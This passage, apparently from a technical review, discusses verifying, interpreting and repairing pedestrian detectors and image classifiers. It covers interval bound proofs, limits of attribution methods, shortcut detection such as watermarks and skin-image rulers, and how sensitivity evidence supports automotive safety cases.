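Nearly all the images that passed with 75 activations failed with 450, which is still only about 2% of the layer. The results are consistent because each describes a different region. But a safety engineer would need a reason from outside the mathematics to choose one of them.

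For the leg channels, researchers could take a photograph of a pedestrian in plain view and define the region as all values of the seven leg maps between zero and their values for that photograph. They could then check whether any combination in the region would make the detector miss her. Ablation tests only the case where all the values are zero. A proof would cover the whole region, though this would include combinations that no real photograph produces.

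### Proofs about detectors

A detector outputs many boxes instead of one class, so researchers have to decide what should stay the same before they can verify it. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on finding objects in sonar images, states a property for the detector YOLOX. If the noise in the image stays below a set limit, a box's objectness must stay above a threshold and its class must not change. But the paper describes verifying networks as large as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases.

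Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, bound the position of the box using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For example, the edge filter in the first section gave 18 for a patch with two dark and two bright pixels. If each pixel can be up to 1 higher or lower, the result lies between 14 and 22. Passing such ranges through every layer gives a range for each side of the box, from which the method calculates the lowest possible overlap with the correct box.

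For the 40-pixel-wide box in the earlier example, the proof that the overlap stays above the usual threshold would succeed if the ranges allowed a sideways shift of up to 10 pixels, but fail if they allowed a shift of 20.

A proof can fail even if the detector works, because the ranges are often too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, although the answer is always 0. The error can grow from layer to layer, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

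Cohen and colleagues tested their method on runways seen from a landing aircraft and on handwritten digits. Street scenes are harder because they contain many people and non-maximum suppression can discard a correct box. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) both describe verification as an open problem. α,β-CROWN, which won both years, calculates tighter bounds than plain intervals. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. This approach leaves no unchecked gaps, unlike a search in steps.

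The competition includes a very small detector, a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes 52×52-pixel images. A 1,600×800 colour image contains about 470 times as many values. The network outputs 125 numbers at each of 13×13 positions, which would fit five reference boxes and 20 classes, since 5 × (4 + 1 + 20) = 125. The tools have to prove that at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence when the pixels change within a set limit. This property doesn't by itself limit how far the box may move.

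Even a valid proof may not hold exactly for the software in a car. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations when checking counterexamples, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, but acknowledge that the status of borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. The verification tools can also contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in the design and implementation of earlier tools.

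Another approach, median smoothing, avoids analysing the layers. According to *LipSSD*, it gives guarantees for the coordinates and classes of boxes. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and uses the median of the results. A small change in the image can shift this median only by a limited amount. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not to the original one.

All these guarantees for detectors cover only small changes in pixel values. They don't cover a parked car in front of a pedestrian's legs, because the car changes many pixels by a large amount. Researchers could in principle define a region that contains such changes, but they would need to specify every car, colour and position in it.

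### When an explanation is no better than a guess

An attribution method scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to the output. Many heatmaps display these scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with two common properties can't reliably answer certain questions about how the output changes when a feature does.

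A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

sum of contributions = *f*(image) − average of *f*(baseline)

A method is linear if it treats the terms of a sum independently. If a model's output is *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂), for example, the method must assign *x*₁ the same contribution as it would if *f*₁ were the whole model.

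Both properties sound desirable, but a model with one variable shows the problem. Let *x* be the share of a pedestrian's legs that is visible. It is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. With a single variable, completeness alone determines the contribution, which must be *f*(0.5) − *f*(0):

| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(0.4) | *f*(0.5) | *f*(0.6) | Contribution of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
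| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Showing slightly more of the legs raises the score in model A, doesn't change it in B and lowers it in C, yet the contribution is the same in all three. Models B and D behave identically near the photograph, but the contribution differs between them. This is because the contribution depends on a distant baseline, while the question is about small changes to this photograph.

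The general proof uses the same idea. For any two kinds of behaviour near an image, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models that behave in these ways but receive the same attribution. They do this by changing the models' outputs outside the neighbourhood of the image, which a reasonably large neural network can reproduce. If an analyst who sees this attribution reports a dependence with probability *q*, the chance of being right is *q* for the model that has the dependence and 1 − *q* for the one that doesn't. These chances add up to 1, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without looking at the model.

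This worst-case result shows that the attribution alone can't guarantee a correct answer, but training might rarely produce the models for which the attribution fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight datasets. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Two complete and linear methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which applies Shapley values to input features), did little better than guessing in almost all the tests.

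On the three image datasets, each feature was a single pixel, which usually has very little effect. Attributions for a larger area, such as a pedestrian's legs, might do better in practice, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a head channel and a leg channel carry the same information, and two copies of a detector are equally accurate, but one relies on the head channel and the other on the leg channel. A ranking that is faithful to both copies has to change between them, so it isn't stable.

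### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, so it doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. An analyst can use the gradient to answer questions about sufficiently small changes, but may not know how small the changes must be. In the experiments, these three methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but not on images.

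The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because its values generally don't add up to the difference from a baseline. Grad-CAM may still be unreliable, and the tests with planted weaknesses and trivial controls give separate reasons for caution.

Ablation isn't complete either. In the earlier example of max(*a*, *b*), the separate effects of removing each channel add up to 0, although removing both lowers the score by 1. But ablation measures the change in the output directly, so it correctly shows what happens when a channel is set to zero.

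It can still mislead an analyst who wants to know the effect of a small change. If *x* in the table were a channel's activation, setting it to zero would lower the score by 0.6 in each of models A, B and C. That result would not show whether a slightly weaker response would raise or lower the score.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a question about a network's behaviour precisely, then running the network on enough changed inputs to answer it.

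For a single feature, they calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the feature can vary over a range of length δ, the output can change by at most *L* per unit, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε. If the output changes by ε at some point, it can't return to its original value within a distance of ε/*L* on either side. A stretch of length 2ε/*L* therefore shows some change, and a random test value lands there with probability 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* random tests, the chance of having found the change is

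1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

Suppose the feature is the share of a pedestrian's legs that a mask covers, from 0 to 1. If the score of her box can change by at most 4 per unit and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.2, each test has a 10% chance of success. Twenty tests then have an 88% chance of finding the change, and 44 tests have a 99% chance. If the score doesn't depend on the mask at all, the test never gives a false alarm.

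The calculation requires a known limit *L*, so it suits the score of a candidate box better than the final list of detections, where a box can suddenly disappear. The number of runs it requires also grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time.

The answer still applies to one photograph. To learn how often the detector fails when something hides the legs, researchers need to repeat the test on many pedestrians. If none of 300 randomly chosen pedestrians shows the failure, they can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 1% of pedestrians in the population they sampled. Unlike the proofs, this statistical estimate applies to people who are not in the test images.

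## Weaknesses found in trained models, and attempts to repair them

Proofs and tests with planted weaknesses both start from a failure described in advance, but developers also need to find unknown weaknesses and remove them without damaging the rest of the network. Researchers have found some by inspecting heatmaps and hidden layers, mostly in classifiers. Their repairs have worked best when they knew exactly which images contained the misleading cue.

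### The horse and the watermark

The best-known case is an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this in 2019 with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups. Researchers call such a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

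*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains how SpRAy works. The software first makes a heatmap for every image, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's score backwards, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The shares that reach the pixels form the heatmap.

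The software then compares the heatmaps in pairs:

similarity = exp( −*d*² / 2σ² )

Here *d* is the distance between two heatmaps, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as *d* grows. With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The software links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, then calculates a few coordinates for each so that strongly linked heatmaps end up close together. Finally, a person looks at the groups.

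Heatmaps that are bright on the watermark form one group, and those that are bright on the animal form others, so an engineer can look at a few pictures from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps. The engineer still has to recognise that the watermark is irrelevant, because an unusual group may also reflect a rare but valid way of recognising a horse. To confirm the weakness, researchers must also add the watermark to other pictures and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag.

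### Plasters and rulers in skin images

Grouping heatmaps works best when the cue is always in the same part of the image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) searched four medical datasets for cues whose position varies. One of them, ISIC2019, has 25,331 photographs of eight types of skin lesion. Colourful plasters appear near harmless lesions, while rulers and pen marks often appear beside malignant ones. A classifier that learned this pattern could label a melanoma harmless because there was a plaster in the photograph.

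The researchers applied LRP to a ResNet50 classifier but stopped at a hidden layer, after the third of the network's four blocks. They kept only the highest relevance in each channel, so each photograph became a list with one number per channel and no record of position. They then grouped photographs with similar lists.

For the melanoma photographs, the researchers compared grouping by hidden relevance with grouping ordinary heatmaps. The heatmaps revealed the dark circle that a microscope leaves around the image, but photographs with rulers were scattered among the rest. Grouping by hidden relevance brought the rulers together and, in another example, produced a group of photographs that all contained a plaster. The researchers also grouped channels by how the classifier used them across photographs, and found some that focused on rulers and on a bluish tint.

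The researchers did not plant these weaknesses, but ISIC2019 was already known for its plasters and rulers, so they knew what a suspicious group might look like. It is harder to judge how well they would have done with an unfamiliar cue.

A cue can also be too common to stand out. In another of the datasets, the researchers added a constant signal to half of the heart recordings that showed one condition. Those recordings formed a clear group, but the group looked like the network's normal way of recognising the condition. An engineer looking for outliers could miss a pedestrian detector's reliance on legs in the same way, because if the detector uses legs for nearly every pedestrian, the heatmaps that are bright on legs will form the main group.

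The hidden layer can help to find more examples of a cue once a few are available. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the layer's activations for photographs with the cue from those for photographs without it, then used the classifier to rank the remaining photographs. Some of the highest-ranked photographs without a "ruler" label contained rulers. The layer therefore carries information about rulers, though this doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

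### Seals and black ice

*On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) examined a detector instead of a classifier. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN to find harbour seals in 1,974 drone photographs from Glacier Bay National Park. On held-out photographs, the detector reached a mean average precision of 0.95 out of 1.

Heatmaps of the same seal detector differed by method. The brightest point lay inside a labelled box for 125 of 132 seals with LayerCAM, 122 with LIME and 92 with HiResCAM. The researchers also ran the detector again after altering the seals in the images. Masking the seals removed 97% of the detections, replacing them with noise removed 80%, and blurring them removed 21%.

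Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' outlines and not on shortcuts in the background. The masks show that the background alone is rarely enough for a detection, but the detector could still use the ice as supporting evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the alterations themselves may disturb the detector. Control masks on nearby ice would help measure this effect.

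The weakness appeared among the false alarms, where the detector mistook several patches of black ice for seals, one with a confidence of 0.58. The heatmaps were bright on the ice, which suggested that the patch itself, and not its surroundings, caused the error. Otherwise they added little to what the misplaced box had already shown, and a person still had to look at the photograph to recognise the black ice.

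To confirm the weakness, the researchers could compare the rate of false alarms in photographs with and without black ice. They suggest adding more photographs of black ice to the training data, but they don't test this repair, so its effect on new photographs and on ordinary accuracy is unknown. Their error analysis also concentrates on false alarms, although missed people matter more in a pedestrian detector.

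### Grouping the failures of car cameras

When test images have labels, engineers can collect every image that a network got wrong and group the failures by likely cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this, HUDD and SAFE.

HUDD uses LRP to calculate the relevance of every neuron in each layer for each image on which the network failed. For each layer, it uses these relevances to measure the distance between every pair of images and repeatedly merges the closest groups, then picks the layer with the tightest groups. SAFE groups images that look alike using features from VGG16, a separate network trained beforehand on everyday photographs, and does not use the internals of the network that failed.

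The remaining steps are nearly the same. Engineers look at a few images from each group and name the cause, such as a closed eye in a system that tracks a driver's gaze. They supply new unlabelled images, and the software picks out those that resemble the failures. The engineers label these images, and the software retrains the network on them and the original data.

In principle HUDD has an advantage, because it groups images by what influenced the wrong answer, while SAFE might group them by a resemblance unrelated to the failure. But HUDD requires access to the network and an implementation of LRP that suits the network's layers. Its distances are also noisy. If 10,000 irrelevant neurons each differ by 0.01, together they add as much to the distance as one important neuron that differs by 1.

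Attaoui and colleagues report that SAFE performed better overall than HUDD, used less time and memory, and improved the retrained networks by up to 35%. A larger comparison by Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, also favours the black-box approach. They tested 99 combinations of features and grouping methods on six networks, most of them for cars, with tasks that included estimating a driver's gaze, predicting the steering angle and noticing an unattended child. The best combination used features from a separately trained network, as SAFE does. On average, 94.3% of the images in a group shared the same cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. This combination also worked when a cause accounted for fewer than 10% of the failures.

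The researchers had created these causes themselves, for example with poor lighting or a badly adjusted camera. Such changes affect the whole image, which probably helps a method based on visual similarity. Pedestrians with hidden legs may look less alike, because the objects hiding them, such as a hedge, a van or a pushchair, look so different.

Both methods also need failures to analyze. If a test set contains no pedestrians behind parked cars, there are no such failures to group. But for failures that have already occurred, the results suggest that engineers can often find the cause without examining the feature maps of the network that failed.

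### Changing the training data

The most direct repair is to add the images that the network handles badly to the training data and train it again. To make better use of the images they already have, developers can also divide them into groups by class and cue, such as horses with a watermark, horses without one, and the same two groups for each other animal.

Delzer and Bender tested three repairs of this kind. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups where the network does worst.

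Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images with an image generator, which alters a training image slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A person then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose the generator makes the watermark on a photograph bolder, and the classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". The face is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training set with its original label. After retraining on many such photographs, the classifier should rely less on the watermark.

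### Removing a direction from a hidden layer

Other repairs act on a hidden layer and require a direction that represents the cue. Researchers can estimate this direction from images of one class by subtracting the average activations for images without the cue from the average for images with it. Suppose two channels average (6, 5) for horses with a watermark and (2, 2) for horses without one. The difference is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. If the images came from different classes, the direction would also include some of the differences between horses and other animals.

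Projection, also called P-ClArC, removes the cue by setting every image to the same value along this direction:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*) *v*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *z* is the average for images without the cue. For a horse with activations of (6, 5), *v* · *a* is 7.8 and *v* · *z* is 2.8. The projection multiplies the difference, 5, by *v*, which is (0.8, 0.6), and subtracts the result from *a*. This leaves (2, 2), as if there were no watermark.

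The projection also changes images that never had a watermark. A clean picture with activations of (4, 4) becomes (1.76, 2.32) and loses any useful information along that direction. A "reactive" version reduces this damage by changing only some images, such as those in which the cue seems to be present.

A different repair, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty:

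total loss = usual loss + λ (∇*y* · *v*)²

The term in brackets is the rate at which the score *y* changes along the cue's direction *v*, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If one unit of movement along *v* raises the "horse" score by 3, the penalty is 9λ. If training reduces that effect to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.25λ.

Pahde and colleagues tested these repairs on cues they had inserted, so that they could put the same cue into every test image. Adding a microscope-like circle to the skin photographs reduced the accuracy of the uncorrected ResNet50 from 87% to 28%. With reactive projection, accuracy stayed at 87% without the circle but reached only 60% with it, so much of the weakness remained.

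Plain projection was more harmful, with 83% accuracy on images of the digestive tract without the inserted cue, compared with 97% for reactive projection and for the penalty. These results come from new test images, but the cues were inserted circles and timestamps. The results don't show how much a classifier improves when the cue is a plaster, which varies in colour, shape and position.

### Comparing the repairs

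Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. They used ResNet-18 throughout, on nine versions of five datasets. Eight of the versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the "two-sided" versions, the cue agreed with the class in 98% of the images. In the "one-sided" versions, the cue was nearly absent from one class and present in half the images of the other. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

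The ninth version used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which nobody had planted or strengthened the cue. The classifier had to judge a follicle's maturity from its cell layers, but more mature follicles also tend to be larger.

Accuracy on the validation images did not reveal the weaknesses. A classifier trained on tissue samples from two hospitals was 99% accurate on validation images, in which the colour of the sample nearly always matched the diagnosis. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

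The table gives the average accuracy (%) over the four groups on new test images. All the methods received correct labels for the cue except CFKD, which doesn't need them.

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
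| Blond hair; gender, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour; hospital colour, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour; hospital colour, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle maturity; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Mean of all nine versions | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD performed best in six of the nine versions, but Bender also helped to develop it. The judge in the experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. In practice a person would be the judge, and with four altered images for each original, a set of 1,000 images would require 4,000 judgements.

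The conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. It normally uses images held out from training, but here it had to use training images, most of which the network had already memorised. It did better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

Delzer and Bender don't report ordinary accuracy after the repairs, but their figures set limits on it. In the first row of the table, Group DRO averaged 61.3% over the four groups and 50.3% in the worst, so the two large groups averaged at most 72.3%. Those groups make up 98% of the original mix of images, where accuracy would therefore be at most about 72%, compared with 97.5% on the validation images before the repair. The same calculation for CFKD, whose worst group scored 88.3%, gives at least 89%. A repair can raise the average over the groups while making the network much worse on the images it usually receives.

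### When nobody has labelled the cue

In practice, images are rarely labelled by whether they contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy but failed for four of the nine versions. Automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They already knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

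The watermark was unexpectedly difficult for SpRAy, which became known for finding one. Every photograph in this experiment had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. Of the 30 photographs SpRAy assigned to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, only six belonged there.

Poor labels weakened the repairs. With labels from SpRAy, the penalty method's average on the smiling task fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. An engineer might not have noticed the drop, because SpRAy also supplied the labels used to choose the best settings.

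Even correct labels are of limited use when a group has only two validation images, because its accuracy must be 0%, 50% or 100% and a poor repair can pass by luck. In one of the hair-colour versions, projecting at the first layer did best on the validation images, although the sixth layer was best on the test images.

SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planned. Some tissue images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in one version of the data all of these images belonged to the same class. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender did not investigate either cue further because they had no labels to measure its effect, so it remains unclear how much these cues influenced the classifiers' answers.

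The repairs were therefore most likely to work when the cue was simple, its labels were accurate and there were enough counterexamples for both training and validation. For hidden legs, a developer could meet these conditions by labelling whether each pedestrian's legs are visible and collecting several hundred examples where they aren't. But with that many examples, ordinary retraining might be enough.

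### Editing the weights

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that may need only one example. They take an image with the misleading cue and a copy with the cue removed, then change the weights of one layer so that its output for the original image matches its output for the cleaned copy.

It is hard to do this without changing the response to other images. Suppose a layer has weights (2, 3), and the image with the cue gives it the inputs (1, 1). The output is 5 for this image and 2 for the cleaned copy. Subtracting 1.5 from both weights is one of many changes that would reduce the first output to 2, but if the first input is common in ordinary images, this change would affect many of them.

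The method therefore changes a weight less when its input is stronger in other images. If the sum of the squared values is 100 for the first input and 1 for the second, the new weights are about (1.97, 0.03). The image with the cue now produces 2, while an ordinary image with the inputs (1, 0) produces 1.97 instead of 2.

Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varies, so they estimate how much an edit to each layer would help. They adapt Integrated Gradients to follow the change from the image with the cue to its cleaned copy, score each layer by how strongly its contribution aligns with the possible edit, and choose the layer with the highest score. They call this score a proxy, so engineers should still check the edited network on new images.

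They report good results with a single cleaned image and also tested the method on skin lesions. But somebody has to recognise the cue before cleaning the image. The argument that the edit preserves other behaviour also depends on the network having been trained on images both with and without the cue. An editor can paint a ruler out of a photograph, but a cleaned copy of a pedestrian behind a car would have to show legs that the camera never recorded.

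### The missing failures

Published cases give a poor idea of how often these methods succeed. A team that finds a watermark has a striking example to publish, but one that finds nothing has little to report, whether its network is sound or its method missed the weakness. If 20 teams each examined a different detector with two weaknesses, and together found 10 of the 40, readers might see only the 10 successes and never learn that 30 weaknesses were missed.

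The examples also overlap. Rulers and plasters in skin images appear in both the work of Pahde and colleagues and the audit by Dreyer and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used skin images from the same archive. Repeated success on such familiar data is weak evidence of how these methods would handle an unfamiliar cue in street scenes. The comparison by Delzer and Bender is valuable partly because it reports the failures, but there too the researchers knew the main cue in advance.

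Planted-cue tests can measure how many weaknesses a method misses, but the planted cues may be unusually easy to find. To estimate how many are missed in a real detector, two teams could search it independently and compare their lists. If the first team finds eight weaknesses, the second finds six, and four are on both lists, then the second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about twelve in total, and the two teams have found ten of them. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same difficult ones.

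## What a sensitivity result adds to a safety case

After searching a detector for weaknesses, a manufacturer still has to decide whether to put it in a car, and it defends that decision in a safety case. Burton and colleagues measured their leg channels with a safety case in mind, and their paper also gives a formula for what any such measurement would have to establish.

### How engineers build a safety case

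Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, describes how engineers work from the top down. They start with a goal for the whole vehicle, divide it into goals for its components, and continue until test results or other evidence can support each goal directly. They also state the conditions under which the argument holds. Part of the case for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

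```
Goal: the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for this vehicle
  Conditions: city streets, daylight, speeds up to 50 km/h
  Goal: it finds pedestrians whose legs are hidden
    Evidence: miss rate on photographs of such pedestrians
  Goal: it finds pedestrians in crowds
    Evidence: miss rate on photographs of crowds
```

Such an argument can fail even if every test result is correct. For example, the photographs may come from wider streets than the car will use, or the required miss rate may be too lenient. Burton and colleagues mark six points where engineers have to justify a step. Two of them, the assumptions about the environment and the performance required of the detector, concern the whole system. The others are the training process, the training data, the test data and the evidence of performance. The measurements of leg channels bear mainly on the test data.

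### From a measurement to a probability

Engineers can't prove that the detector gives the correct output for every image, because they would need a complete specification of the correct output, and nobody can list in advance everything a pedestrian might look like. Burton and colleagues instead use a kind of contract. If an image *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, the detector's output M(*i*) must satisfy the guarantees *G*. For example, *A* might limit how much of a person is hidden, and *G* might limit how far the detector's bounding box may be from the correct position.

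No real detector satisfies its guarantees every time, so the contract requires a minimum probability ρ. Engineers can't measure this probability over all possible images. They measure something on a sample *s* and rely on an implication:

E(*s*) > measurement target ⇒ ρ( G(*i*, M(*i*)) ) > contract performance

In words, if the measurement E on the sample exceeds its target, the probability that the detector meets its guarantees exceeds the required level. Both the sample and the images in use have to satisfy *A*. In the simplest case, E is the share of tests that the detector passes. Suppose the contract requires a probability of 99% and the engineers set a target of 99.5% on 10,000 photographs. A detector that passes 99.6% of the tests exceeds the target, but the engineers still have to justify the inference from that result to a probability above 99%.

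Burton and colleagues also allow several measurements, each with its own target, so a sensitivity result could in principle support the claim alongside ordinary tests. But they set no target for the leg channels, and they state the detector's requirements with placeholders, such as "FN%" for the permitted share of misses, instead of numbers. It is also unclear which results would count as good, because a sound detector responds to legs too.

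### Four tests of evidence

To use evidence in support of a safety claim, engineers need a sample that can reveal faults and represents the conditions of use, a measurement relevant to performance, and grounds for extending the result to all the inputs the detector may receive. Burton and colleagues apply these criteria to ordinary test images and to the hidden-layer search of Huang and colleagues, but not to their own sensitivity analysis.

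Sensitivity analysis is most useful for helping tests reveal faults. A detector that is very poor at finding people with hidden legs can still pass if the test set contains hardly any such people. Engineers can use masks to create the missing cases, and a suspicious channel can help them choose which masks to try. But they also need to know how often the method finds real weaknesses. Nobody has shown that the measurements of lower-body channels differ between a detector that relies too heavily on legs and one that doesn't.

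Relevance is harder to establish. Missing a person in an ordinary test is the kind of failure the safety case is about, but a fall in a channel's activity is not. To show that such a fall predicts failures, engineers would have to compare channel activity with miss rates across many detectors. Without that comparison, they cannot use any level of channel activity to justify a statement about the miss rate.

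The leg experiment used only pedestrians from one city whom the network had already detected, so they don't represent everyone a car will meet. Even a better sample of masked pedestrians would show only how the detector responds to hidden legs, not how often something hides them. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in plain view and 75% of those with hidden legs. If 4% of people have hidden legs, it misses about 4% of people overall, but if 20% do, it misses about 16%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) makes the same general point that failure rates depend on how often difficult conditions occur, which engineers can never know exactly for open streets.

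Evidence from inside the network might have an advantage in extending the result to all inputs. The same weights process every image, so engineers who fully understood how a detector finds people could draw conclusions about untested images, as programmers do about untested inputs when they read source code. But a label and a percentage for a few channels fall far short of that understanding. A channel that responds to legs in Munich may respond to something else in snow, and later layers may combine it with other channels in ways that had no effect on the sampled images.

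### What a confirmed weakness can refute

Burton and colleagues call their measurements counter-evidence. A weakness can count against a safety case by contradicting the claim about the detector's performance or by showing that the test data are too weak to support that claim.

The contract allows some failures, so a single missed pedestrian doesn't contradict it. Engineers need to know how common the failures are. If the detector misses 75% of people with hidden legs and they make up 4% of pedestrians, these misses alone amount to 3% of all pedestrians, so a claim of 99% reliability is false. If they make up only 0.1%, the misses amount to 0.075% and the claim could still be true. Because such a small group barely affects the overall rate, the manufacturer can set a separate requirement for it, as Burton and colleagues do for partly hidden people.

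The test data can be inadequate even if the detector passes every test. Suppose it finds 99.6% of the people in a test set that contains nobody with hidden legs, but only 96% of the people on the street. The measurement has exceeded its target and the performance is still too low, which refutes the implication in the formula. Showing this requires both a passed test and a count of failures outside it. Burton and colleagues report neither, so their measurements give a reason to check the test data but don't prove that the data are inadequate. An accident would be much worse than an unnecessary check, so the hint can be valuable even if it is often wrong.

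A correct hint also saves a lot of testing. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a condition in which the detector fails three times out of four. Engineers who test random images need about 40,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If they suspect the condition and can collect examples of it, three images are enough.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose engineers believe there is a 50% chance that a detector has a certain kind of weakness, and their method never raises false alarms. If the method finds 90% of such weaknesses, an empty result lowers the chance to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the chance is still 41%. Engineers can estimate this success rate by planting weaknesses and counting how many the method finds, but the estimate will probably be too high.

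### How many images without a failure?

Counting failures has a simple statistical basis. If a detector fails on a proportion *p* of images, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*

| Independent images without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
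|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 38 | 7.6% |
| 383 | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The leg experiment used 383 Munich images. Burton and colleagues don't report how many of them contained a missed pedestrian, so 0.8% is the lowest bound the images could have supported. One such image would raise it to about 1.2%.

The bound also requires the images to be independent and representative. If they came in groups of ten showing nearly the same scene, they would provide little more evidence than 38 independent images, and the bound would be 7.6%. An overall bound can also hide a much weaker one for the people most at risk. If each image showed one pedestrian and 4% of the pedestrians had hidden legs, only about 15 images would show such people. Even if the detector missed none of those 15, it might miss up to 18% of pedestrians with hidden legs in general.

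At a failure rate of one in a million images, a camera that takes 30 images per second would fail on average once every nine hours or so. Recording three million consecutive images would take about 28 hours, but the images wouldn't be independent. If engineers kept one image every ten seconds to make the images more nearly independent, they would need more than 8,000 hours of driving to collect three million.

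Measurements of feature maps can't replace any of these test images, because knowing that a channel responds to legs doesn't rule out failures on untested images. The measurements could replace test images only if someone had shown that they predict the failure rate, and showing that would require observing many failures.

Sensitivity results can help engineers choose which images to collect. If 4% of pedestrians have hidden legs, a random sample has to include about 7,500 people to contain the 300 needed for a bound of 1% on their miss rate. Engineers who already suspect the weakness can collect those 300 directly.

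*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* separates statistical uncertainty, which a confidence interval describes, from doubts about whether the evidence is complete and whether engineers understand the system and its surroundings. Testing more images of the same kind narrows the interval without settling those doubts. A sensitivity result can show that the evidence leaves out a condition that matters, though it can't narrow the interval.

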